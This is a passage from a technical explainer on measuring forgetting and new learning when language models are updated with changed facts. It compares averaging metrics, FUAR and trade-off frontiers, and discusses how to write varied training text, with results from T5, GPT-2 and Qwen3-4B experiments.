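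The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and then exponentiates, gives equal weight to equal proportional changes. The geometric mean of perplexities of 10 and 1,000 is 100. Cutting the hard fact's perplexity by a tenth lowers the mean to 94.9, and halving the easy fact's perplexity lowers it to 70.7. The arithmetic mean is more sensitive to proportional changes in large values, so a fall of 80 points in a group's arithmetic mean could come from broad learning or from a few very surprising strings becoming less surprising.

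*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour et al., 2025) extended the *TemporalWiki* test to 2014–2024 and averaged the logarithms of the perplexities instead. It scored only the proper nouns in each passage, since names carry much of the factual content. It also subtracted the score of a reference model trained from scratch on data up to July 2024, to correct for some months being harder than others. A score of 0.031 means a perplexity about 3.1% above the reference model's. These scores are easier to compare across months and groups than perplexities in the hundreds.

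### When doing nothing has the best average

Accuracy is easier to interpret than perplexity, but averaging it can produce a strange result. In *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, Jang and colleagues updated T5, a Google model with 737 million parameters, on a year of news articles. They measured the percentage of answers that matched exactly, so higher is better. "Plain training" does not protect old facts. Modular, which they designed, freezes the part of T5 that reads the input and adds a second, small one to learn the news.

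| Method | Invariant facts (%) | Updated facts (%) | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 24.17 | 1.62 | 12.9 | 3.0 |
| Plain training | 12.89 | 10.17 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| RecAdam | 13.20 | 12.55 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Mix-review | 13.92 | 6.49 | 10.2 | 8.9 |
| LoRA | 16.58 | 12.77 | 14.7 | 14.4 |
| K-Adapter, three added layers | 19.76 | 12.66 | 16.2 | 15.4 |
| Modular | 20.29 | 12.66 | 16.5 | 15.6 |

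The arithmetic mean lets a high score on one group of facts fully offset near-total failure on the other. The model without an update scores 12.9 on this measure, compared with 11.5 after plain training, even though it gets fewer than one in fifty updated facts right. Plain training gained 8.55 points on the updated facts but lost 11.28 on the invariant ones, so the average fell.

The harmonic mean does not:

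harmonic mean = 2 × unchanged × changed / (unchanged + changed)

The harmonic mean is 2 × 24.17 × 1.62 / 25.79 = 3.0 for no update and 2 × 12.89 × 10.17 / 23.06 = 11.4 for plain training. It stays close to the lower of the two scores, so a method needs reasonably good scores on both groups to get a high mean.

Several recent projects average scores for new learning and retention. *AWARe* (2026) defines retention as accuracy after training divided by accuracy before. By that definition, plain training retained 53% of T5's score on the invariant facts and Modular retained 84%. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025), which tests AI agents on a sequence of programming tasks, adds a parameter for weighting stability or plasticity more heavily. When one score is close to zero, such weights affect a harmonic mean less than an arithmetic mean. Leaving the model without an update scores higher than plain training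 on the arithmetic mean once the invariant facts have more than 43% of the weight, but on the harmonic mean they need about 93%.

But the harmonic mean can overcorrect. For the model without an update, one extra point on the updated facts would raise it from 3.0 to 4.7, while a perfect score on the invariant facts would raise it only to 3.2. It is also sensitive to how hard each test is. The answers about updated facts are much longer in this test set, which may explain part of the low score on them. If so, the harmonic mean gives most of its weight to a score that partly reflects answer length. It should not be used for perplexities, because lower perplexity is better and the harmonic mean stays close to the lower number. A model that does well on only one group of facts would therefore look better than it should.

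The choice of mean affects whether plain training appears worthwhile, but not which method wins, since the modular method came first on both means here. Most people who want an updated model would probably say plain training was worthwhile, because a model with almost no recent knowledge fails at the task, but that judgement depends on what the model is for.

### Facts forgotten per fact gained

Jang and colleagues proposed a ratio of their own for the T5 experiments, called FUAR (forgotten / (updated + acquired) ratio):

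FUAR = points lost on invariant facts / (points gained on updated facts + points gained on new facts)

Lower is better. Zero means that the model forgot nothing, and 1 is supposed to mean that it forgot one fact for every fact it gained. Plain training raised the score on new facts to 3.77%, from a starting score that the published ratios put at about 1.88%. Its FUAR is:

(24.17 − 12.89) / ((10.17 − 1.62) + (3.77 − 1.88)) = 11.28 / 10.44 = 1.08

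Modular reached 4.65% on new facts, so its FUAR is 3.88 / (11.04 + 2.77) = 0.28. FUAR was 0.33 for K-Adapter, 0.55 for LoRA, 0.84 for RecAdam and 1.74 for Mix-review. Unlike a mean, the ratio uses changes from the model's scores before the update, so it measures the update's effect rather than how good the model already was.

FUAR is calculated from percentage points, and the groups differ greatly in size, so it does not give the number of facts forgotten per fact gained. Plain training lost 11.28 points on the 17,474 invariant facts, or about 1,970 facts. It gained about 79 of the 924 updated facts and 15 of the 797 new ones, so in this test set it lost about 21 facts for every one it gained. Modular lost about 5.5 for every one it gained. These ratios depend on how many facts the researchers collected, so they don't measure the true ratio of facts lost to facts gained either, but they do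 show that a FUAR near 1 is not evidence that a model gained as many facts as it lost.

Dividing loss by gain also obscures how large each one is. In a smaller experiment, plain training at a learning rate of 0.0005 lost 9.3 points on invariant facts and gained 7.0 on recent news. At 0.001, it lost 13.0 and gained 9.9. The two runs have almost the same FUAR, 1.33 and 1.32, but they produced quite different models.

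The ratio is even less informative at the extremes. When Jang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2, Mix-review ended slightly above its starting score on invariant facts, which gave it a perfect FUAR of zero. But it gained only 1.2 points on recent news, while K-Adapter with two added layers gained almost 2.0, lost 0.26 on invariant facts and got a FUAR of 0.13. A model that learned a single fact and forgot none would also get a perfect zero. Any run that gains nothing is labelled "no gain", however much it forgets. Three GPT-2 runs with too high a learning rate all got this label, after losing 6.0, 12.7 and 15.1 points on invariant facts.

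Mix-review had the worst FUAR of all the methods on T5 and the best on GPT-2. The two experiments used different learning rates, amounts of news and test procedures, so the reversal may have little to do with the models. Either way, a method's FUAR in one set-up is weak evidence of its FUAR in another.

FUAR can also miss forgetting when a model is updated more than once. The researchers trained T5 on a tenth of the news articles, either all at once or in two successive updates, the first half of the year and then the second. With plain training, the two-step model remembered fewer of the invariant facts, 9.40% against 11.86%, yet its FUAR was better, 1.06 against 1.53. For the two-step model, the ratio counted gains only on facts from the second half of the year. It left out the drop from 20.60% to 14.37% on facts from the first half, which the model had learned one update earlier. Averaging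 the gains over both halves, as in the single update, gives the two-step model a FUAR of 1.51, almost the same as the single update's.

### Forgetting and intransigence over many updates

Researchers who study long sequences of tasks usually report average accuracy, the mean score over every task so far. After ten tasks, nine of the ten scores are for old tasks, so the mean mostly reflects retention. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) points out that average accuracy can't isolate plasticity because it combines learning of the current task, retention of earlier ones and the interference between them.

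Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed separate measures for the two sides. Forgetting is the best score the model ever had on an old task minus its score now. Intransigence, meaning the inability to learn something new, is the score that a reference model reaches on the newest task minus the score of the model under test:

forgetting = best earlier score − current score

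intransigence = reference model's score − updated model's score

In their example, a model scores 0.7 on its first task right after learning it, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on that same task after learning each of three more. Its forgetting is its best earlier score minus its final one, or 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Measuring from the first score would give only 0.2 and leave out the temporary improvement after the second task. However, using the best earlier score overstates forgetting in a long series of noisy tests, because the highest of many scores is probably a lucky one. The overstatement grows with the number of tests.

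For factual updates, this measure of forgetting makes sense only on unchanged facts, since the model is supposed to stop giving its old answers about changed ones.

Intransigence needs more adaptation. Chaudhry and colleagues measured it against a reference model trained on the data for all tasks together, old and new. That works when the tasks are compatible. When facts change, the old text contradicts the new, and a model trained on both may well learn the changed facts worse than the updated model does. For example, if the full-snapshot models in *TemporalWiki* served as the reference, training on the differences would have negative intransigence in every month. Chaudhry and colleagues would read this as old knowledge helping with new learning, when it would only mean that the reference was weak.

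A simple substitute is the best score any tested method reached on the changed facts, which in the T5 experiment was LoRA's 12.77%. Measured against that score, the model without an update has 11.15 points of intransigence and no forgetting, plain training has 2.60 points of intransigence and 11.28 of forgetting, and Modular has 0.11 and 3.88. Plain training therefore learned less and forgot more than Modular, which is not obvious from either a mean or FUAR. The weakness is that every method's intransigence changes whenever someone tests a method that scores higher on the changed facts.

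### Comparing methods along a frontier

Plotting the two scores against each other avoids choosing weights. A result lies on the frontier if no other result is at least as good on both groups of facts and better on one. In September 2021, the *TemporalWiki* frontier consisted of RecAdam and Mix-review, so the choice of weights determined which of them won. K-Adapter was not on the frontier because Mix-review beat it on both groups. In November, K-Adapter was the only method on the frontier because it scored best on both unchanged and changed facts, and in December the same was true of Mix-review. No choice of weights could have changed the winner in those two months.

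In the T5 experiment, the unchanged model, Modular and LoRA are all on the frontier of invariant and updated facts. Modular has the highest weighted arithmetic mean when invariant facts get between 3% and 74% of the weight. The unchanged model has the highest mean above that range, and LoRA has the highest below it. Reporting the range is much more informative than reporting a single average. LoRA's place on the frontier is fragile because its lead over Modular on updated facts, 12.77% against 12.66%, is only one fact out of 924.

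One point per method is still not a fair comparison, because most methods have settings that trade retention for learning. A low learning rate protects old facts and a high one learns new ones, so a method may look forgetful only because its developers chose an aggressive setting. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, therefore ran each method at many settings and compared the resulting curves. They taught 1,000 quiz facts to a model with 1.3 billion parameters and tested what it kept on other question sets, including NaturalQuestions, a test of general knowledge. Some of their runs, made with the simplest kind of gradient step, show what such a curve looks like:

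| Method | Learning rate | F1 on the 1,000 taught facts | F1 on NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00005 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LoRA | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| LoRA | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| LoRA | 2 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Raising the learning rate makes the model learn more of the taught facts and forget more of what it already knew, until the rate is high enough to wreck the model. Comparing the methods at the same learning rate would be misleading. At a rate of 0.02, LoRA retains more than full fine-tuning, 0.11 against 0.05, but it has also learned much less. It is better to compare retention when both methods have learned about the same amount. Where both score about 0.4 on the taught facts, they retain the same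 amount. Where both score a little under 0.6, LoRA retains 0.09 and full fine-tuning 0.05. A single pair of runs could not have shown that LoRA's advantage appears only when the model has to learn a lot.

Lin and colleagues made their main comparison in the same way, using the best optimiser for each method. At the same level of new learning, the score on NaturalQuestions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, by 71% with LoRA and by 11% with their own method, which changes only a few entries in a large memory built into the model. Each percentage is relative to the starting score, and the model with the built-in memory started higher than the ordinary one. This difference in starting scores probably doesn't change the ranking of the methods, because the gap between 11% and 71% is so wide.

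Comparing trade-off curves can be unfair when one method is tried with more settings than another, because each extra run is another chance of a lucky point on the frontier. For one plot, Lin and colleagues combined three ranks, four scaling factors and three learning rates for LoRA, but tried only four learning rates for full fine-tuning. The extra runs favoured LoRA, so they can't explain the new method's lead over it. A related problem is choosing settings based on results from the final test. Li and colleagues limited this by tuning their methods on only the first 10 time steps before running them over more than 100 months.

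### What to report beside an average

Any average should be reported with each group's scores before and after the update. Readers can then apply their own weights and distinguish a method that improves both groups from one that improves one group at the expense of the other. Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, make this case for AI agents that keep notes in an external memory. Two such systems can have the same accuracy even if one overwrites its notes at every contradiction and the other keeps its old notes. If most test questions call for an update, the system that always overwrites will score well. Ding and Wu therefore report accuracy separately for cases where the memory should change and cases where it should not, and give the harmonic mean only as a supplement. For factual updates, the changed group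 should be split further into updated and new facts.

Every table should include the "no update" row, because readers need it to see that training on the differences made the model worse in November 2021, and that a day of training on a full snapshot brought almost no improvement on average.

Readers also need to know how much of a difference could be due to chance, such as the choice of test facts. On new facts, Modular scores 4.65% and plain training 3.77%, a difference of 7 facts out of 797, which is about what chance in drawing the questions could produce. On invariant facts, Modular leads by over 1,200 facts out of 17,474. Ding and Wu estimate this uncertainty by redrawing their test episodes at random 2,000 times and recomputing the scores. They redraw whole episodes because questions about the same episode tend to succeed or fail together. Facts about the same footballer probably do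 too, so a test of factual updates should redraw subjects rather than single facts.

Scores also vary between training runs, and a developer can measure this variation only by repeating the run. Li and colleagues ran one of their methods three times. On the unchanged facts of earlier months, its distance from the reference model was 0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.001 between runs. Lowering the peak learning rate from month to month reduced that distance to 0.010, a change much larger than the variation between runs. It also reduced the distance on changed facts from 0.018 to 0.010. They relied on perplexity for such tests because they had trouble finding accuracy-based versions with a signal clearly above the noise.

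Where possible, a report should include more than one measure of retention. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) plots separate frontiers for perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on quiz questions. In its best run, perplexity improved from 13.15 to 12.72 while quiz accuracy fell from 25.6% to 25.2%. That drop is within the spread between runs, but a model could also lose more facts while its perplexity stayed steady. The result also depends on where forgetting is measured. Kim and colleagues found that a model's answers often suggested severe forgetting even when a classifier newly trained on its internal representations could still recover nearly everything.

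If people use a model between updates, an evaluation should report its worst month as well as its average. *ARROW* (2026), which studies agents that learn a series of tasks, tracks the lowest score that each old task reaches after the agent has learned it, because a final average misses a drop that later training repairs. In *TemporalWiki*, where lower scores are better, training on the differences has a better four-month average than no update, 378.7 against 388.0, but a worse score in its worst month, 416.5 against 404.6. In November, the August model without updates did better than the updated one.

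## Writing the training text for new facts

The monthly GPT-2 updates used whatever Wikipedia's editors had written about a fact. A developer who wants a model to learn a particular fact can write the training text instead. The simplest way is to repeat one sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain", until the model gives it a high probability. The developer can also state the fact in many wordings, add questions with answers, and include some consequences, such as the league Messi now plays in. Repetition teaches the sentence faster, but varied text makes the fact more useful and does less damage to facts the model learned earlier.

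### Reciting a fact and using it

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (O'Neill, 2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters. The main test set has 247 one-sentence facts about invented things, such as a metal called Zorvathine that melts when it cools below −10 °C. The repeated-statement runs trained on two nearly identical versions of each fact's sentence. The varied runs used 24 generated examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions with answers, worked-out consequences and contrasts with what people would normally expect. Both kinds of run trained a LoRA adapter added to the model.

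A model from a different family wrote five types of test question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training on a single fact, and the last column shows the untrained model's score with the fact in its prompt.

| Question type | Example | Repeated statement | Varied examples | Fact in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is unusual about Zorvathine? | 97 | 88 | 99 |
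| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C? | 95 | 83 | 93 |
| Application | How could you liquefy a solid piece? | 52 | 73 | 91 |
| Composition | Could a Zorvathine container hold liquid nitrogen? | 40 | 60 | 83 |
| Counterfactual | Does cooling it make it melt or freeze? | 23 | 50 | 75 |

The repeated-statement runs took 24 training steps and the varied runs took 96, but repeating the sentence for more steps did not close the gap. The counterfactual score stayed at 21–23% even after 192 steps.

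These scores use strict grading, which requires the model to state the conclusion the question asks for. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that merely states a fact implying the conclusion. If the model responds to the question about liquid nitrogen by saying only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, it passes under lenient grading but fails under strict grading. With 96 steps each, varied examples scored 10.1 points higher than repeated statements under strict grading but 13.6 points lower under lenient grading. Strict grading is the better guide for developers whose users expect a direct answer.

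O'Neill trained on 32 facts with several kinds of example to find out which part of the varied text mattered. After training on repeated statements, the lenient score was 27.4 points above the strict one. With 24 differently worded recall and paraphrase prompts, none of which drew a conclusion, the gap shrank to 5.4 points. Training on examples that did draw conclusions gave a score 8.7 points lower than training on the rewordings. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from varied prompts rather than worked reasoning.

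The wording of test questions can hide the difference between training on varied examples and training on one repeated statement. When a question mentioned the usual expectation and asked what happens instead, the counterfactual score of the model trained on the repeated statement rose from 23% to 99%, because it could now answer by reciting that statement. On a second set of invented facts, where many questions had this flaw, the advantage of varied examples after training on a single fact was too small to distinguish from zero.

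### Learning twenty facts in a row

The difference is larger when the model goes on to learn other facts. O'Neill trained on one fact, merged its LoRA addition into the model's weights, and repeated the process until the model had learned twenty facts. At the end, strict accuracy on the earlier facts was 1% with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples. These averages exclude the counterfactual questions.

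The repeated-statement model had learned the facts, answering 65% of the questions correctly before any later training, but its score on a set of general-ability tests fell from about 80% to below 40%. With only 24 training steps per fact, the general score fell less, to 54%, but accuracy on the earlier facts was still only 6%.

O'Neill also tried context distillation. The teacher is the model with the fact in its prompt, and the student is the same model trained to give the same next-word probabilities without the fact in its prompt. The student trains on text the teacher generates in the offline version, and on text it generates itself in the online version, also called on-policy distillation.

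| Method | Strict accuracy after learning (%) | Strict accuracy on earlier facts after twenty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 61 | 1 |
| Varied examples | 71–72 | 46 |
| Offline distillation | 71–72 | 14 |
| Online distillation | 77–78 | 27–32 |

Online distillation gave the best accuracy at first, but varied examples preserved more. By the twentieth fact, 35–46% of the distilled models' outputs had got stuck in loops, so their accuracy scores partly reflect this looping. It seems to have happened because the teacher changed along with the student. In a separate experiment with a different training length and different questions, accuracy on earlier facts was 21% after distilling from the current model and 54% after distilling from a frozen copy of the original. Distilling from the frozen copy did not reduce general ability. Training on varied examples gave 53% accuracy in that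 experiment but reduced general ability by 16 points.

The second fact set gave a similar result for retention. After twenty facts, strict accuracy on the earlier ones was 31–49% with varied examples and 1–7% with repeated statements. The average difference was 35.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 29.8 to 41.9. Even with varied examples, the model still lost many of the earlier facts over a longer sequence. When O'Neill continued to one hundred facts, accuracy levelled off at 25–28%.

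### The text for later facts matters more

In those comparisons, the earlier and later facts had the same kind of training text, so we can't tell from the results which set's text was responsible. O'Neill therefore varied the two separately. In each run, the model learned one of 24 facts from either repeated statements or varied examples, then learned ten later facts, the same in every run, from either kind of text. For the test, O'Neill used only questions that the model could answer immediately after initial training with either kind.

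| Text for the earlier fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied text for the later facts raised retention by 38.8 points in the first row and 36.4 in the second, an average of 37.6. Using it for the earlier fact had no clear effect, lowering retention by an average of 2.4 points with a confidence interval from −9.2 to 4.1. The model with two weights behaved the same way, because the damage to fact A did not depend on how the model had learned A. Even if a developer writes varied text for March's transfers, the model can therefore still forget them if April's update repeats single sentences.

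O'Neill cautions that a broader breakdown in the model's output could also explain this result, so it doesn't prove that a repeated sentence overwrites particular facts. After later training on repeated statements, 3–4% of outputs got stuck in loops, compared with none after varied examples, and accuracy with the fact in the prompt was 45.5 points lower. Excluding questions on which any model's output had broken down reduced the main effect only from 37.6 to 36.8 points, but less visible damage could remain. In another experiment, a penalty on drift during repeated-statement training raised retention from 1% to 36% and cut the loss of general ability from 66 points to 5, which suggests that general damage accounts for much of the extreme forgetting.

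Another possible remedy is to remove the part of each update that conflicts with earlier facts. O'Neill computed the gradient for questions about earlier facts and subtracted the part of the new update that would raise the loss on them, leaving the update orthogonal to that gradient. Retention improved by only 1.4 points, about the same as after subtracting a random direction of equal size. The gradient predicted the immediate effect of the next update well (correlation 0.795), but it did not predict forgetting over the whole sequence. The test covered only five earlier facts. O-LoRA, which makes each new low-rank addition orthogonal to the previous ones, did not solve the problem either.

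### What remains of a forgotten fact

A model that fails every question about a fact may still find its sentence unusually likely. O'Neill measured the logarithm of the statement's probability before training on it, right after, and at the end of the sequence:

share retained = (end − before) / (right after − before)

For facts that failed every strict question after twenty rounds, the median share was 69% with repeated statements and 79% with varied examples. Training on similar sentences also raises the probability of statements the model never saw, and correcting for this lowers the shares to 57% and 67%. The figure for varied examples is uncertain because it comes from only three forgotten facts.

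The model's mistakes also suggest that it was failing to retrieve the old facts. After repeated-statement training, 225 of 327 wrong answers about forgotten facts (69%) contained material from a later fact, as if a model asked for Messi's club named the club of a player from the latest update. However, a sentence's probability is only a trace of the fact and does not establish that the model could still use it.

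### Why varied wording makes a fact usable

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, explain why wording matters. They wrote six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, covering details such as birthplace and employer. They trained small language models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on the other half.

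With one biography per person, the model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly, even though it could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with its sentences shuffled, it answered 96.6% correctly. Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them. Five orderings of the same six sentences raised accuracy to 70%, compared with 41% for five wordings in a fixed order.

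To see where the model stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read them from its internal state. When the model had trained on only one biography per person, the classifier could barely identify a person's employer until the word just before the employer's name. The model had linked the employer to the particular sentences that preceded it rather than to the person. After training on varied and shuffled biographies, the classifier could identify nearly all six facts before the text stated any of them. In varied text, the person's name is the most reliable clue to each fact, so the model learns to use it.

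Questions can partly replace rewording. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the others, even with only one biography per person. Their percentages probably overstate the effect for an existing language model, because their model was trained on nothing else. Qwen3-4B still answered about half of the application questions correctly after training on one repeated sentence.

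### Slow learning and hallucination

Even with good text, models learn unfamiliar facts slowly. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by whether PaLM 2-S, a Google language model, could already answer them. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer across ten prompts, even when they sampled several answers at random. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts.

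The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, which Gekhman and colleagues used as a measure of hallucination. The relationship was close to linear:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × known share − 8.3 × unknown share

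Each share is the number of known or unknown examples the model had learned, divided by the size of the whole fine-tuning set. Learning a set of only unknown facts would therefore lower the score by about 8 points.

The harm extended to facts the model had known well. After fine-tuning only on unknown facts, it answered 95.6% of the questions about its best-known facts correctly when training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. Fine-tuning on its best-known facts instead gave 98.7% and 98.4%. Repetition alone therefore did not cause the drop, although repeated passes also increased forgetting in the T5 experiments of Jang and colleagues. Stopping early or removing the unknown examples prevents most of the harm, but neither is much use for an update meant to teach unknown facts.

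Varied wording doesn't remove this drawback. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model on invented biographies, with new wording each time. The model first learned general patterns, such as which birthplaces were common. It then made no progress on individual people for a while before learning who was born where. This plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

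When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse, and mixing in old biographies only partly prevented it. The model initially made confident but wrong predictions about the new people, so learning about them required large corrections. Its attention patterns, which control what earlier words it draws on, stayed stable, and a simple network without attention forgot in a similar way, so the damage was probably in the layers that store the associations.

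Learning a new fact can also make its answer more likely in unrelated contexts, according to earlier evidence described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). This fits the wrong answers from Qwen3-4B that contained later facts.

### Generating restatements at scale

Writing dozens of examples by hand for every changed fact is impractical, so recent methods use a language model to generate them. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, compared several kinds of generated text. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the Wikipedia source articles for 3,449 obscure quiz questions. The model answered 7% of the questions correctly before training, 16% after repeated training on the articles, 26% after training on paraphrases and 48% after training on generated questions and answers. Active Reading,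 in which a model proposes ways to study each article and then applies them to write training text, reached 66%, matching the original model's score with the articles in its prompt.

Paraphrasing soon stopped helping as the amount of text grew, probably because there are only so many ways to reword an article. This seems to conflict with O'Neill's finding that rewording a fact helped more than working out its consequences. Scale may explain the difference. O'Neill's experiment used 24 examples for a one-sentence fact, while Lin and colleagues generated about 4 billion words with each method, or more than a million per quiz question. The Wikipedia articles were probably also in their model's pretraining data, so their results may apply more to making obscure facts easier to recall than to teaching new ones.

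Other projects go beyond paraphrase. *PASTA* (2026) generates both paraphrases and question-answer pairs from news articles. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) turns 36 source documents into blogs, question-answer pairs and textbook chapters, and finds that presenting material in these different formats helps models learn. A simple system may be enough to produce such text. In *SPA* (2026), a small fixed set of prompt templates matched or beat more complex methods on three benchmarks. Generators trained by reinforcement learning could lose variety as they produced more text.

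Generated text can also introduce errors. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reduces this risk by giving the generator the source documents as it writes. The paraphrasing prompt in *KItCAT* (2026) requires the generator to keep every fact and add none, while changing the vocabulary, sentence structure and style.

### A worked set for one transfer

Suppose a developer is updating a model in September 2021, and the source says that Messi left Barcelona and joined Paris Saint-Germain in August. A training set for that fact could include these examples:

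| Kind of example | Training text |
|---|---|
| Player first | Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain. |
| Club first | Paris Saint-Germain's squad now includes Lionel Messi. |
| News report | Lionel Messi joined Paris Saint-Germain in August 2021 after leaving Barcelona. |
| Forum post | I still can't get used to seeing Messi in a PSG shirt. |
| Question about the player | Which club does Lionel Messi play for? Paris Saint-Germain. |
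| Question about the club | Which former Barcelona player joined Paris Saint-Germain in August 2021? Lionel Messi. |
| Contrast with the old answer | Messi no longer plays for Barcelona. His club is Paris Saint-Germain. |
| Question about the past | Which club did Lionel Messi play for in 2019? Barcelona. |
| Consequence | Messi now plays in the French league, because Paris Saint-Germain does. |

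If the developer generates 24 examples, a reasonable split would be twelve restatements, eight questions about the present and four examples spread across the last three kinds. No experiment has established this mix. Restatements get the largest share because they did most to make the invented facts usable, and questions are included because they worked better than paraphrases on the Wikipedia quiz. The consequence about the league needs its own source, since the announcement may not mention the league. The developer should shuffle these examples among those for other transfers, so that Messi's name predicts the club better than the surrounding text does.

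The test questions should come from a separate process, as in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), which generates 200 to 300 short training documents about each invented entity. For Messi, the test could ask who employs him or which city he plays home matches in. It should also ask about his birthplace and a former teammate who stayed at Barcelona, such as Sergio Busquets.

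Some of the restatements should include a date, such as "In September 2021, Lionel Messi was a Paris Saint-Germain player." That sentence remained true after he moved to Inter Miami in 2023, but the undated "Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain" became outdated and would have to be corrected in the next update.

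## Facts that contradict what the model already holds

Teaching a model Messi's new club means replacing an old answer, while teaching it a debutant's club only means adding one. If replacing an answer does more damage than adding one, a developer should handle changed facts with more care than new ones, even when the training text looks the same.

### Adding and replacing facts in GPT-2

Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, compared learning new facts with learning contradictory ones in the language models GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters), GPT-2 XL (about 1.5 billion) and GPT-J (about 6 billion). They used CounterFact, a collection of about 17,000 short factual statements with false alternatives. They trained each model on 2,000 statements, the old facts, and then on 1,000 others. To test contradictions, they then trained it on 1,000 statements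 that contradicted the second set. None of the later statements contradicted the old facts, so if a model forgot any old facts, the later training had damaged knowledge that it didn't need to change.

The researchers also tried to store new facts in particular parts of the network. During the earlier training, they added up the gradients for each neuron, a unit that computes one number. They could then train only the neurons that earlier training had used little, or only the heavily used ones, and freeze the rest. A third option was to train the neurons that received the largest gradients from the new facts.

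Adding new facts that didn't contradict the old ones did little harm to old knowledge. In GPT-2 small, accuracy on the old facts stayed near 93% after plain fine-tuning and above 98% when only little-used neurons were trained, though those neurons learned new facts more slowly. Training on contradictory facts severely damaged old knowledge, as these results for GPT-2 small show. Each cell gives the percentage of old facts kept, then the percentage of contradictory facts learned.

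| Neurons trained | 10 contradictions | 100 contradictions | 1,000 contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.7 / 100 | 23.8 / 99.8 | 18.2 / 99.1 |
| 8,000 little-used | 90.9 / 2.0 | 43.3 / 5.9 | 21.8 / 28.3 |
| 8,000 heavily used | 62.2 / 97.2 | 53.0 / 93.6 | 20.0 / 99.5 |
| 8,000 with the largest new gradients | 59.6 / 98.8 | 54.2 / 96.9 | 19.9 / 99.6 |

The little-used neurons kept 91% of the old facts after ten contradictions only because they learned almost none of the ten. With 1,000 contradictions, they kept few old facts and learned few new answers. GPT-2 XL also lost old facts, even in runs where it failed to learn the contradictions.

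### Is contradiction the cause?

In the top row of the table, where all neurons were trained, ten contradictions did more damage than a thousand. If contradiction itself were destroying the old facts, a thousand should have destroyed more of them than ten. Training repeatedly on ten sentences may be harmful whatever their content. Clemente and colleagues used the smaller sets only for contradictions, so we can't tell from their results whether ten additions would have done as much damage.

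With full fine-tuning, the contradictions also got more training, because the models needed about twice as many passes to learn them as to learn the additions. The extra training can't be the whole reason the models lost old facts. In the LoRA runs, where both kinds of fact had the same training settings, the models learned the contradictions poorly and still lost the old facts. But the contradictions came a stage later than the additions, when the old facts had already been through one round of interference. A third stage with another thousand additions would have been a fairer control.

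O'Neill notes that forgetting also grows with how far an update moves a model's weights, and contradictions probably move them further. Suppose a model has no information about a debutant and gives each of 100 clubs a probability of 1%. Training raises the right club's score with a push of 0.99 and lowers every other club's with a push of 0.01. For Messi, the model gives Barcelona 95%, so training raises Paris Saint-Germain's score with a push of almost 1 and lowers Barcelona's with a push of 0.95. The square root of the sum of the squared pushes is about 1.0 for the debutant and 1.4 for Messi. A first step 40% larger seems too small a difference to explain the gap between 93% and 18%, although many such steps might.

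Models can also forget old facts when the new ones don't contradict anything. This happened when Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned models on new people and when Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned them on unknown facts. Contradiction therefore seems to make interference worse, and the GPT-2 experiments don't establish that it causes a separate kind of damage.

These results may even understate how hard real updates are. The models had learned the contradicted answers only one stage earlier, from single sentences, whereas a pretrained model was trained on a vast number of texts linking Messi to Barcelona. Clemente and colleagues name the simple statements as a limitation, and add that it is hard to track how an update affects the wider knowledge of a larger model.

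### Detecting a contradiction before training

If contradictions are riskier, finding them before the update would help. Clemente and colleagues built a detector that sorts statements into familiar, novel and contradictory. It runs a statement through the model and computes the gradient without changing any weights. It then summarises the neurons' outputs and gradients in each layer by their mean, spread, extremes and quartiles, and passes these numbers to a simple classifier. On a pretrained GPT-2 small, the classifier was right 94.7% of the time. A version that used only the model's output probabilities reached 98.3% and takes less compute because it needs no gradients.

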